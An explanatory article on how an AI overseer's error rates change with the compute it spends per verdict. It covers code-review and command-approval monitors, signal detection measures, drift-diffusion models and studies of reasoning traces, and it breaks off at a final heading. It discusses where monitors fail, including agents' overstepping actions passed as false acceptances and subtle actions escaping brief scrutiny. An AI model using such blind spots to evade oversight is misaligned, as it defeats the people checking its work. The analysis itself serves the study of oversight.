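# How an AI Overseer's Accuracy Grows with the Time It Is Given to Think

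## What an AI overseer decides, and how its errors and costs are counted

An AI overseer is a language model that judges the work of another model, the overseen model. It may decide whether an answer to a mathematics problem is right, or whether a software agent should be allowed to run a command. Developers use overseers because models now produce far more work than people can check. Using more computation per verdict can make an overseer more reliable, but it costs more money and takes longer.

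Code review is a simple example. A coding model writes a bug fix and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change to a shared code base. Before anyone merges the change, a second model reads it and either passes it or flags a problem. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which announced such a reviewer in March 2026, describes a one-line change to a production service that looked routine. The reviewer flagged it as critical because it would have broken the service's authentication. The problem was fixed before the merge, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it alone.

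In that kind of review, several model instances look for bugs in parallel, check one another's findings to remove false alarms, and rank what remains. The average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25, and large changes cost more. One success, picked by the vendor, doesn't show whether a $2 review would have flagged the same line. Answering that requires a curve for a given overseer and kind of work, showing how often the overseer passes bad work and how often it blocks good work at each level of deliberation compute. Deliberation compute is what the overseer uses to reach one verdict, measured in tokens, calls or money.

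### What the overseer spends

Language models write in tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word. Before it answers, a reasoning model produces reasoning tokens, in which it tries approaches and checks them. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, it may produce anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these, depending on the problem. Customers never see the reasoning tokens but pay the same price for them as for ordinary output. Customers can also set the model's effort on a scale that runs, depending on the model, from "none" to "max". The guide lists security and code review among the uses for "xhigh", one step below the top, and advises customers to choose it only when their own tests show a clear benefit.

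The effort setting influences how many tokens the model uses but doesn't fix the number, so the model still uses fewer on simple tasks and more on hard ones. Because hard tasks also produce more mistakes, a plot of accuracy against tokens used that ignores difficulty can make longer thinking look harmful when it isn't.

An overseer can spend more on a verdict in two ways, which Venktesh, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, call sequential and parallel scaling. Sequential compute goes into one longer chain of thought, where each step builds on the last and the overseer can revise an early impression. Parallel compute goes into several independent verdicts on the same item, which some rule then combines. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, write down the simplest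 such rule: ask the model for a score M times and take the average,

ŝ = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_M) / M.

Scoring N candidate answers with M separate verdicts each takes M × N calls. Ten two-minute verdicts use roughly as much compute as one twenty-minute chain of reasoning. They can run in parallel and all finish within two minutes, but none can use the reasoning in another.

How much computation the overseer uses also depends on what it reads. Venktesh and colleagues distinguish outcome verification, which checks only the final answer, from process verification, which checks the reasoning step by step.

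### Two errors, and a trap in their names

A false acceptance is a bad answer or action that the overseer passes, and a false rejection is a good one that it blocks or flags. The false acceptance rate is the share of bad items that the overseer passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of good items that it blocks or flags.

The published literature mostly uses the terms "false positive" and "false negative", but work on answer checking and work on monitoring use them in opposite senses. Papers on answer checking treat "correct" as the positive finding, so a false positive is a wrong answer that the checker accepts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) use the term this way. Work on monitoring treats "dangerous" as the positive finding, so a false positive in Anthropic's *How we built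 Claude Code auto mode* is a harmless action that the monitor blocks.

| | Answer checking | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance | false positive | false negative |
| False rejection | false negative | false positive |

Anyone who carries a "low false positive rate" from one literature into the other will take an annoyance for a danger, or the reverse.

Auto mode also shows why both rates are necessary. It decides whether Anthropic's coding agent may run a command without asking the user. The first stage outputs a single yes-or-no token without reasoning, and is instructed to lean towards blocking. The second stage reasons, but only about actions the first stage flagged. On its own, the first stage blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents (false rejections) and passed 6.6% of a separate set of 52 real actions that had overstepped the user's wishes (false acceptances).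 Adding the second stage reduced false rejections to 0.4% but raised false acceptances to 17%. The design determines the direction of both changes, because the second stage can release flagged actions but can't block any that the first stage passed. These changes alone don't establish whether the version with reasoning is more accurate or only more lenient.

### Separating skill from leaning

An overseer can give each item a suspicion score and flag everything above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false rejections but increases false acceptances. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this tradeoff by plotting the share of bad items flagged against the share of good items flagged at every threshold. Changing the threshold moves the overseer to a different point on the same curve. An overseer that guesses at random has a curve along the diagonal, while a better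 one has a curve that bends further towards the corner where it flags every bad item and no good one.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, reduces the curve to one number. Assume that suspicion scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve for good items and another for bad items, with equal spread. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in units of that spread. Put the good items' average at 0, the bad items' average at d′ and the threshold at t. The false rejection rate is the part of the good curve above t, which gives t = z(1 − false rejection), where z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The false acceptance rate is the part of the bad curve below t, which gives d′ − t = z(1 − false acceptance). Adding the two removes t:

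d′ = z(1 − false acceptance) + z(1 − false rejection).

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, write the same quantity as z(H) − z(FA), where H is the hit rate (bad items flagged) and FA is the false-alarm rate (good items flagged). The criterion is a separate quantity, the threshold's position relative to the midpoint of the two curves. The paper shows how far the two can vary independently in a related decision, whether a model should call a tool. Two small models scored 0.65 and 0.64 on the same test, though one hardly ever called the tool and the other called it most of the time.

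The formula gives auto mode a d′ of about 2.9 for the first stage and 3.6 for the full pipeline. The reasoning therefore seems to have improved the overseer's ability to tell good actions from bad ones, as well as making it more lenient. The evidence is thin, though, because 17% of 52 is only about nine actions, and the good and bad actions came from different collections.

### Why accuracy alone misleads

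In an example with invented numbers, an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are bad. Its overseer has a false acceptance rate of 10% and a false rejection rate of 5%, so it flags 9 of the 10 bad actions and about 50 of the 990 good ones. Only about 15% of the actions it flags are bad. The overseer's accuracy is 95%, but an overseer that passed every action would score 99%.

The threshold makes the problem worse. This overseer has a d′ of about 2.93, and the other two rows below keep that d′ and change only the threshold.

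| False acceptance | False rejection | Bad actions flagged (of 10) | Good actions flagged (of 990) | Share of flags that are right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27% | 9.9 | 272 | 4% | 73% |
| 10% | 5% | 9 | 50 | 15% | 95% |
| 27% | 1% | 7.3 | 10 | 42% | 99% |

Accuracy ranges from 73% to 99%, even though the overseer tells good actions from bad ones equally well throughout. Accuracy is highest where the overseer misses the most bad actions.

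Bad actions are rare in deployment too. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe an OpenAI overseer that rules on what a coding agent may do outside its sandbox, the restricted area in which it works freely. In their illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 reach the overseer and it denies seven. In a separate test the overseer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved themselves. If all of those were harmless, its false rejection rate is 0.9%, and 720 harmless requests would produce six or seven denials with nothing bad among them. Most of the seven denials could therefore be mistakes, even though the same overseer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped. (Users also approve things they don't understand, as Trębacz and colleagues point out, so some of the 0.9% may be good catches.)

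Choosing between two overseers can go wrong in the same way. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 cases, 83 of them violations. Judge A misses 20 violations and wrongly flags 133 good cases. Judge B misses 36 and wrongly flags 69. B has the higher accuracy, 90% to 85%. A has the higher balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of violations caught and the share of good cases passed, at 0.81 to 0.75. A also has the higher d′, at about 1.8 to 1.6. Collot and colleagues call A the better judge because they want to compare how often different models misbehave. For an overseer that has to block things, A is better at these thresholds only if a miss is more than four times as bad as a false flag, because A raises 64 more false flags to avoid 16 misses.

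Accuracy can also fall while discrimination holds steady. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models audit restaurant recommendations, half of which contained a planted error, and varied how the recommending model appeared to describe its own checking. When the evidence wasn't labelled with the restaurant it concerned, a detailed description lowered accuracy from 0.80 to 0.70. The overseers still caught practically every error, but they rejected 60% of the correct recommendations, up from 39%. Chen and colleagues report that d′ went from 2.4 to 2.7, and conclude that the overseers had become more suspicious but no less able. That seems right, though I would not rely on the exact values, because z approaches infinity as the catch rate nears 100%, which makes d′ depend heavily on a statistical correction.

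### Oversight as quality per unit of cost

Error rates measure how good an overseer's verdicts are, but someone still has to decide how much to spend on them. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris (2024) argues that this decision is the larger part of the difficulty. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to judge an AI's actions that keep working when the AI is very capable. Shlegeris thinks the more central case is an AI that takes so many actions that humans don't have time to evaluate them all, though they could understand any one of them given enough time. People usually motivate the research with an AI whose actions no human could understand. In the case Shlegeris describes, better oversight techniques give better verdicts for the same money.

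The argument depends on the budget for each action, because a project that must oversee many actions will spend only a tiny part of its funds on any one. That amount determines how subtle a bad action must be to go undetected. Shlegeris grants that some actions might be too subtle to catch even with the whole project's budget, in which case the distinction makes no difference. But he expects much of the risk to come from early, very powerful models that are not much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that such a model's dangerous action would go undetected if the entire project scrutinized it, and very plausible that it would go undetected in the few minutes of scrutiny it actually gets.

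Shlegeris counts the budget mainly in human labour, and he asks for research on how the quality of human oversight changes with the resources behind it. The same question applies to a model's reasoning tokens. But he assumes that enough effort would eventually expose the bad action, and a model that uses more tokens may repeat its mistake. A reply to the post raises the related problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a long chain of reasoning contains a flaw that is very hard to find.

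OpenAI's code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day by October 2025, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). At Anthropic's $15 to $25 a review, that volume would cost $1.5 to $2.5 million a day.

Shlegeris also distinguishes two ways an oversight process of fixed quality can fall short. Its throughput is too low if the budget doesn't cover enough verdicts, and its latency is too high if verdicts arrive so late that agents sit idle waiting for permission or a model in training learns from out-of-date judgments. A twenty-minute wait is tolerable before a merge. But in OpenAI's snapshot, 72 of every 1,000 actions go to the overseer, and at twenty minutes each, one after another, they would hold an agent up for 24 hours. Running the verdicts in parallel would shorten that wait without reducing the cost,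 whereas a longer chain of thought increases both.

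## Predicting the accuracy curve from evidence-accumulation models

Only measurement can establish the shape of an overseer's accuracy curve, but theory gives reasons to expect one shape over another. Psychologists have studied the same curve in people for over a century. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) traces this work to 1911, when Henmon asked people which of two nearly equal lines was longer and found that their accuracy varied with the time they took. The dominant explanation today is that people gather noisy evidence bit by bit and answer when they have enough. Stone formalized this idea in 1960, and the most widely used version today is the drift-diffusion model. It gives a formula for accuracy after any amount of thinking time, and one extra parameter in that formula puts a ceiling on accuracy.

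### Adding up noisy evidence

Take an overseer that must pass or flag a bug fix. A missing check on an input counts towards flagging and a successful test counts towards passing, while some of what the overseer notices is irrelevant or misleading. Let x be the running balance of this evidence, with positive values favouring the correct verdict. The balance starts at zero, and in each short interval Δt it changes by

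Δx = v·Δt + s·√Δt·ε,

where ε is a fresh random number from the standard normal curve. The drift v is the average rate at which evidence moves towards the correct verdict, and s is the size of the noise. Only the ratio of v to s affects accuracy, so researchers choose a value for s by convention, often 1 or 0.1, as Alexandrowicz (2018) explains in *The diffusion model visualizer*.

Evidence also has a natural unit, which is the change it makes to the logarithm of the odds. An observation that is three times as likely in a bad fix as in a good one triples the odds that the fix is bad, so it adds log 3. Howard, Luzardo and Tiganj (2018), in *Evidence accumulation in a Laplace domain decision space*, show that x can represent this logarithm as evidence accumulates. The drift is then the average amount each sample adds, and the model becomes a version of the sequential probability ratio test,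 a statistical rule for when to stop sampling.

Now stop the overseer after t units of time and take whichever verdict the balance favours. By then the drift has contributed vt on average. The random steps partly cancel one another, so their combined spread grows only with the square root of time, to s√t. The verdict is correct if x is above zero, which has probability

accuracy = Φ(vt/(s√t)) = Φ(v√t/s),

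where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, the inverse of the z in the formula for d′.

Suppose v = 0.5, s = 1 and one unit of time is a thousand reasoning tokens. Accuracy is then 69% after 1 unit, 84% after 4 and 98% after 16. If evidence drifts towards passing on good items as fast as it drifts towards flagging on bad ones, then d′ = 2v√t/s, so doubling d′ takes four times the compute. With enough time, accuracy would get arbitrarily close to 100%.

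### What the model explained in people

Ratcliff (1978), *A Theory of Memory Retrieval*, introduced the diffusion model to psychology as a theory of memory. In its experiments, people memorized a list and then said whether a test item had been on it. Ratcliff proposed that a person compares the test item with every item on the remembered list at once, and that each comparison accumulates evidence with a drift equal to how well the two items match. He wanted to explain both accuracy and the full distribution of response times with the same few parameters, whereas competing models usually dealt only with average times.

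In most such experiments, people choose when to answer. The model therefore has two thresholds, one for each response, and the person answers when the balance reaches either one. *The Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff and McKoon, 2008) reviews how the parts of the model correspond to things an experimenter can change. Harder items lower the drift. Instructions to be careful move the thresholds apart, which makes answers slower and more accurate. If one response is correct more often than the other, the balance may start nearer that response's threshold, or the zero point of the drift may shift. Another parameter is the time spent taking in the stimulus and pressing the key.

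These changes affect response times differently, which makes the model testable. Response times have a long tail of slow answers. When drift falls, the 90th percentile rises about four times as much as the 10th, compared with only about twice as much when the thresholds move apart. An experimenter can therefore tell whether answers slowed because the task became harder or because the person became more cautious.

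Ollman proposed the main early rival to these models, a much simpler account in which people mix blind guesses with slow, careful answers and trade accuracy for speed by guessing more often. Heitz recounts how this account failed. Swensson made the task harder and excluded likely guesses, but accuracy on the remaining answers still varied with time. Reed ruled out fast guesses by making people wait for an unpredictable signal before answering, and accuracy still depended on how long they had. The guessing account also implies that errors are always faster than correct answers, but in some experiments they are slower. With overseers, a similar mix of quick and careful answers could be mistaken for gradual accumulation, because a model that answers some items at once and reasons at length about the rest would also show average accuracy rising with average compute.

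### Why accuracy levels off

The formula Φ(v√t/s) assumes that every item has the same drift. Ratcliff dropped this assumption because people remember some items on a list better than others. In the fuller model, each item's drift is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean v and standard deviation η ("eta"), the drift variability. Ratcliff needed this variability "to ensure that asymptotic accuracy is not infinite", where asymptotic accuracy is d′ after unlimited time.

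The new formula takes one more step to derive. After time t, an item's evidence has two sources of spread. The noise has variance s²t, as before. The differences in drift have variance η²t², because an item whose drift is 0.1 too low falls behind by 0.1 in every unit of time. The average balance is still vt, so

accuracy = Φ(vt/√(η²t² + s²t)) = Φ(v/√(η² + s²/t)).

As t grows, s²/t goes to zero and accuracy approaches Φ(v/η). With the same v and s as before and η = 0.5, the two versions compare as follows.

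| Units of time | Accuracy if all items have the same drift | Accuracy with η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 67% |
| 4 | 84% | 76% |
| 16 | 98% | 81% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 84% |

Noise averages out over time, but an item's drift stays the same. With these numbers, 16% of items have a drift below zero, so the evidence the overseer finds on them points to the wrong verdict. Such an item might be a malicious change with reassuring comments, or a sound fix in ugly code. On an item with a drift of −0.5, the chance of a correct verdict falls from 31% after 1 unit of time to 16% after 4 and 2% after 16. With more thinking, the overseer more reliably reaches the verdict the evidence favors, so its accuracy approaches a ceiling equal to the share of items on which that verdict is correct.

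The ceiling therefore depends on how many items have drifts below zero. Variability alone doesn't create a ceiling: if drifts ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, accuracy would climb slowly but still approach 100%. The normal distribution, assumed for convenience, always puts some items below zero. Ratcliff found that predicted error rates depended on how much of the distribution lay around zero, and little on its exact shape.

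In terms of d′, the curve is

d′(t) = d′max/√(1 + s²/(η²t)),

where d′max is the ceiling. At t = s²/η², noise and drift variability contribute equally to the spread, and d′ has reached 71% of its ceiling. In the example this happens after 4 units. Ratcliff tested the curve on an experiment by Reed, who showed people one, two or four letters, then a test letter, and signalled them to answer between 7 and 4,104 milliseconds later. Ratcliff had already chosen s = 0.08 and η = 0.18 to fit other experiments, which puts the 71% point at about a fifth of a second. Only the height of the curve and its starting time were left to adjust, and the predicted shape matched Reed's data closely. That is better evidence than a good fit with every parameter free.

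There is a complication in carrying η over to a language model. Drift varies between items, but it may also vary between attempts at the same item. Alexandrowicz gives wandering attention as one reason in people. For an overseer, the counterpart might be an early wrong turn in the reasoning that colours everything after it. Call the two parts η_item and η_call. If an overseer makes M separate attempts of length t at each item and adds up the evidence, then

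accuracy = Φ(v/√(η_item² + (η_call² + s²/t)/M)).

Suppose that items and calls contribute equally to the variability in the example, so that η_item² and η_call² are both 0.125. A single chain of reasoning, however long, can't do better than 84%. Many separate chains could reach 92%, because the variability between calls would average out. If all the variability came from the items, many chains would have the same 84% ceiling as one long chain. The value of parallel compute thus depends on how the variability divides between items and calls, which we can't infer from a single curve of accuracy against tokens.

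### Stopping on the evidence instead of the clock

So far the overseer has stopped at a set time. Suppose instead that it stops when the balance reaches +a, giving the correct verdict, or −a, giving the wrong one. Alexandrowicz gives the general formula for the chance of ending at the lower threshold. With the start midway between the thresholds and the same drift for every item, it reduces to

error = 1/(1 + exp(2va/s²)).

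The average time follows from a short argument. When the overseer stops, the balance is +a on correct verdicts and −a on errors, so its average is a × (accuracy − error). That average must also equal the drift multiplied by the average time. Since accuracy minus error works out as tanh(va/s²), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent,

average time = (a/v)·tanh(va/s²).

This link between accuracy and response time is also central to the models that Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005) fitted to perceptual judgments.

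With drift rate v = 0.5, noise s = 1 and decision bounds at ±a = ±2, an overseer that answers when its evidence reaches a bound is right 88% of the time and takes 3.05 time units on average. If it spent exactly 3.05 units on every item instead, it would be right 81% of the time. It would need a fixed time of about 5.6 units per item to reach 88%.

The reason is that a fixed time is too long for some items and too short for others. In this example x is the log odds that the favoured verdict is correct, so a verdict at the threshold always has odds of about 7.4 to 1. When the fixed time ends at 3.05 units, about 41% of items are already beyond a threshold. Another 16% have x within 0.5 of zero, where the odds are at best 1.65 to 1 and the verdict is hardly better than a guess. Stopping when the evidence reaches a threshold spends less time on the clear items and more on the unclear ones.

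Drift variability reduces this advantage. With η = 0.5 and the same thresholds, accuracy is about 78% in an average of 2.9 units, against 74% for a fixed 2.9 units. Raising the thresholds then gains much less than it would if all items had the same drift:

| Threshold a | Same drift for all items | η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% in 3.0 units | 78% in 2.9 units |
| 4 | 98% in 7.7 units | 82% in 8.4 units |

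The ceiling is still 84%, because raising the threshold makes items with negative drift more likely to get the wrong verdict. Much of the added time goes to items with hardly any drift. An item with zero drift takes a²/s² time units on average, which is 4 at the lower threshold and 16 at the higher one, and its verdict is right only half the time at either threshold.

When drift varies across items, slow verdicts are also less reliable than quick ones, because a long deliberation suggests weak evidence. An overseer's threshold would then no longer guarantee the same odds of being correct on every item. In the model, this variation also explains why people's errors are slower than their correct answers in some experiments.

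### A curve to fit to the data

Someone who wants only to describe how accuracy grows can do so without a theory of the process. The usual method is the response-signal experiment, of which Reed's is an early example. The experimenter presents an item, waits for an unpredictable time, and then signals the person to answer at once. Because people don't know when the signal will come, they approach every item in the same way, and the experimenter controls how long they think. Researchers commonly summarize the results with an exponential approach to a limit:

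d′(t) = λ(1 − exp(−β(t − δ))) for t > δ, and 0 before that.

The intercept δ is the time before answers become better than chance, the rate β is how quickly discrimination then rises, and the asymptote λ is the level where it stops rising. For an overseer, δ would be the compute it needs before its reasoning helps it judge the item, and λ would be the limit on its discrimination, however much compute it gets.

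Heitz gives an example of why it helps to separate how fast accuracy rises from its final level. Heitz and Engle compared people with high and low working memory on a task that involved naming a letter surrounded by distracting ones. With deadlines between 200 and 700 milliseconds, both groups started near chance and reached about the same final accuracy, but the group with high working memory got there faster. A test at a single intermediate deadline would have shown a difference in accuracy without showing that it disappeared with more time.

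Comparing overseers at a single budget carries the same risk. For example, two overseers might both have δ = 1, with λ = 2 and β = 1 for the fast one and λ = 3 and β = 0.2 for the slow one. The fast overseer has the higher d′ after 3 units (1.7 versus 1.0), but the slow one has the higher d′ after 11 units (2.6 versus 2.0).

The exponential curve flattens much sooner than the diffusion model's curve, which makes it less reliable for estimating a ceiling. In the example with η = 0.5, d′ reaches 71% of its ceiling after 4 units but takes 37 units to reach 95%. An exponential that starts at zero and reaches 71% at 4 units gets to 95% in fewer than 10. The two curves can look alike over a narrow range of budgets and still imply different ceilings, so a fitted λ is most trustworthy when the data extend well into the flat part of the curve.

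The experimenter also needs to set the time allowed, because letting people answer when they like and sorting their answers by how long they took can be badly misleading. Heitz shows this with simulated data in which accuracy is 50%, 70% and 90% at deadlines of 225, 325 and 425 milliseconds. But within a single deadline, accuracy rises with response time if errors tend to be fast, stays flat if errors and correct answers take equally long, and falls if errors tend to be slow. An overseer's token counts are therefore not a safe guide to the effect of more compute, even among items that seem equally hard, and someone has to vary the compute to measure that effect.

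Response signals have their own drawbacks. If the delay is long, people may decide well before the signal and then just wait for it. A short delay can interrupt the decision process before it would have stopped by itself. Heitz nevertheless reports that when Dambacher and Hübner compared response signals with announced deadlines on the same people and task, the two methods gave surprisingly similar curves, with somewhat lower accuracy under response signals.

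### Where the model may not carry over

Psychologists built the diffusion model for much quicker decisions than an overseer's. Ratcliff and McKoon restrict it to single-stage decisions that take less than about 1 to 1.5 seconds on average, and they give reasoning tasks as an example of what it doesn't cover. In *Modeling Response Times for Two-Choice Decisions*, Ratcliff and Rouder (1998) say it may apply somewhat beyond a second, but they expect much longer decisions to involve several attempts. A chain of reasoning that tries one approach, abandons it and starts another fits that description well. Evidence from different attempts might still add up in roughly the way the model assumes, but the human data don't establish that it does.

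A related difficulty is that the standard model assumes constant drift, meaning that evidence arrives at the same rate throughout the decision. *Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff, Smith and colleagues, 2016) describes decisions that take a second or two, but the assumption can fail even within half a second. In *Humans Optimize Decision-Making by Delaying Decision Onset* (Teichert, Ferrera and Grinband, 2014), people saw two overlapping streams of moving dots and had to report the direction of one while ignoring the other, which was more conspicuous. At first the conspicuous dots dominated the evidence, and attention took time to isolate the right ones. When the instructions stressed accuracy, people raised their thresholds and also started accumulating later, which left out some of the misleading early evidence.

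Starting to accumulate evidence later can improve accuracy if the early evidence is misleading. Let the drift be −0.5 for the first unit of time and +0.5 afterwards, with s = 1. Accuracy is 31% after 1 unit, 50% after 2 and 69% after 4. An overseer that ignored everything from the first unit would reach 81% after 4, despite using less evidence. An overseer might be misled early on in a similar way if it reads an agent's confident summary of its work before reading the work itself. In that case, someone who measured the curve only at small budgets would greatly underestimate accuracy at larger ones.

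The most direct challenge to the model comes from Rafiei and Rahnev (2021), *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model*, which used the kind of experiment the model was meant to explain. Twenty people each completed 5,000 trials. On every trial a striped patch appeared for 33 milliseconds, and the person said which way it was tilted. The experiment used five levels of contrast and five levels of time pressure, which ranged from none to so extreme that answers were near chance. Most earlier studies had compared only two levels of time pressure, which is too few to show the shape of a curve. The main analysis excludes five people who couldn't answer fast enough in the fastest condition, but including them gave very similar results.

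Three measures followed a U shape as time pressure eased: the gap between the average times of errors and correct answers, the spread of response times relative to their average, and the skewness of response times. Errors were 13 milliseconds faster than correct answers under the most extreme pressure, 38 milliseconds faster at the next level, and 51 milliseconds slower with no pressure. Rafiei and Rahnev then fitted the standard model, in which contrast changes only the drift and time pressure changes only the thresholds. Fits with two common software packages reproduced none of the three U shapes. Simulations across a range of parameter values reproduced only the U shape in the gap between errors and correct answers, and only under the assumption that the evidence can start beyond the thresholds when these are very close together.

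This failure concerns the distribution of response times more than the accuracy curve. The same fits matched the relation between d′ and average response time fairly well, except under the most extreme pressure. That condition also produces two of the three U shapes, and when Rafiei and Rahnev removed it, the model could account for the skewness but still not for the other two effects. They note that a 33-millisecond flash may be an unsuitable test and that they did not try most published extensions of the model.

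More importantly for overseers, time pressure altered nearly every parameter when Rafiei and Rahnev fitted each condition separately. From the second-fastest condition to the slowest, the estimated drift rate rose by 2.89 standard deviations and the distance between the thresholds by 2.45. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that people with more time gathered better evidence per unit of time as well as more of it. However, the separate fits were still imperfect, and they don't show that every change was necessary. Recordings from monkeys also suggest that time pressure does more than lower a threshold. Heitz and Schall found that neurons involved in planning eye movements responded more strongly under time pressure and were more active at the moment of choice, whereas the model predicts lower or unchanged activity at that moment.

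An overseer with a larger budget may likewise reason differently, for example by running a test it would otherwise have skipped. Its drift at 1,000 tokens would then be a poor guide to its drift at 16,000. One way to check is to fit the curve at small budgets and test whether it predicts accuracy at a large one. In the running example, accuracies of 67% at 1 unit and 76% at 4 units are enough to determine v and η relative to s, and the model then predicts 81% at 16 units. The version without drift variability, fitted to the first point alone, predicts 96%. About a hundred items at 16 units would be enough to distinguish the two predictions. A result well above 81% would suggest that the extra compute had changed the evidence the overseer finds, or that the drifts don't follow a normal distribution.

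## Checking whether a language model's reasoning accumulates evidence

The diffusion model makes three predictions that researchers can test on a reasoning trace, the text a language model writes before it answers. Decisions should take longer when the evidence is weaker. Each piece of evidence should count the same whenever it arrives, because the balance is a simple sum. And more time should never lower average accuracy across items, provided that each item's drift is constant and drifts are normally distributed across items with a mean above zero. Language models only partly meet these predictions. In almost all the tests, models solved problems themselves, and none of the tests below had a model judge another model's work.

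### Counting letters one at a time

The cleanest test uses a task in which the right weight for each piece of evidence is known exactly. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, showed seven language models a sequence of letters, one per turn of a conversation, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. In the standard version the sequence had 40 letters, 22 of one target and 18 of the other. Give each letter a value x of +1 for one target, −1 for the other and 0 for anything else. The sign of

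z = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₄₀

is then the answer, which makes z the diffusion model's balance without the noise.

The models had to wait until the last letter. Each then answered the same sequence twice, once directly and once after thinking, with an identical conversation behind it. Xue and colleagues varied the length from 20 to 60 letters and also varied the coherence, the difference between the two counts as a share of all target letters, from 0.05 to 0.20. To find out which letters had influenced an answer, they fitted the regression

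preference = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀x₄₀ + error,

where the preference is how strongly the model favours one target over the other at the end. Correct counting gives every position the same weight w.

Direct answers gave most of the weight to the last few letters, a little extra to the first, and hardly any to the long middle. In five of the seven conditions, they scored worse than a coin flip on a measure that punishes confident mistakes. They did worse still on longer sequences, even though the gap between the counts grew from 2 letters in 20 to 6 in 60.

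A leaky accumulator would produce most of this pattern. If the balance decays with a time constant of 10 letters, a letter seen 20 turns before the end has exp(−2), or 14%, of the influence of the last one. But Xue and colleagues warn that the regression can't distinguish evidence whose influence fades from evidence that had little influence to begin with.

Thinking made the weights nearly uniform and improved the score at every length and coherence. So the prediction of equal weights holds when the models reason, but not when they answer directly. The number of reasoning tokens fits the diffusion model less well, because it grew markedly with the number of letters in all seven models and fell only weakly as the coherence rose. An accumulator with a threshold would stop early on lopsided sequences, and at a given coherence it should take no longer over 60 letters than over 40. Exact counting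 requires covering every letter, however lopsided the totals.

The traces that Xue and colleagues inspected also look like counting. The models listed the letters again, wrote down running totals and sometimes rechecked them. The researchers picked the detailed examples as illustrations, and they didn't rule out that the model already had a count internally and that thinking only made it usable. The largest of the seven models uses 12 billion parameters per token, so frontier models may count better without thinking. If overseers work the same way, though, the tokens spent on a code review will depend more on the size of the change than on the subtlety of the bug.

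Practice with feedback didn't make up for the lack of thinking. When the models played ten games in one conversation, answering directly and learning after each game whether they were right, they became more confident but gave the correct answer less probability and relied even more on the last letter.

### When the evidence itself is noisy

The evidence in letter counting isn't random. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to the one the diffusion model describes. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show it half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then names the button that shows red more often. Forty-six people completed 100 games each and were right about 61% of the time, compared with 68% for the best possible strategy.

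Guiomar and colleagues fitted a memory parameter to each player's choices. It is zero if all evidence counts equally, positive if old evidence fades and negative if the earliest evidence dominates. Extended reasoning usually moved models' parameters towards zero. In one game, the evidence switched from favouring button C to favouring button A around round 11. When weighted by the fitted memory of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the evidence also switched to A at high reasoning effort but still favoured C at low effort.

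Extra evidence also helped the models more when they reasoned at length. Going from 2 rounds to 15 raised their success rate by 40 percentage points on average, compared with about 3 points for models that had to answer in a single token.

Reasoning helped much less with choosing which button to press. In the eight models tested at both low and high effort, it cut the losses from misreading the evidence by 10.9 points and the losses from poor sampling by 3.0 points. Every model sampled worse than people did. An overseer that decides which files to open or which tests to run may therefore interpret what it finds well but still look in the wrong places.

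### Trace length and human response time

If harder decisions take longer for people and for models, the same items should be slow for both. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) found in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* that longer model traces predicted longer response times in people, both between items of the same task and between tasks.

The match between models' token counts and human response times could arise because long questions take everyone longer. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), a study of people and models looking for the best explanation of some facts, question length correlated at 0.67 with human response time. The correlation between tokens and response time remained highly significant for GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model in the same family, after controlling for length,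 so difficulty seems to matter as well as reading time. The effort setting apparently doesn't affect the match, since *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports no change in two GPT-OSS models when the setting changed.

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, argues that such correlations are incomplete because two reasoners can agree on which problems are hard and still differ in when they give up. Wang reanalysed the public data, including 4,091 human attempts at 400 visual puzzles in which the solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. In the five reasoning models with enough right and wrong answers for the main comparison, trace length correlated with human time at only 0.16 to 0.30.

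Wang then compared successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. People's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failures, while the models' successful traces were about 21% shorter than their failed ones. Many people who failed had stopped after a few edits, although others had worked for a long time. Failed model traces contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful traces of similar length.

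A set of short questions about physical and social situations gave the same pattern. The pattern did not hold on a third task, which asks for a two-way judgment about relations between things. On that task, successful attempts were longer than failed ones, both among people and among models. This task is the closest of Wang's to an overseer's verdict, but each model made only five to eight errors on it, too few to support a firm conclusion.

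These comparisons also can't show what happens when one model thinks longer about one puzzle. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the 21% comes from comparing different models on the same puzzle, and weaker models may simply write more.

### Why long traces are often wrong

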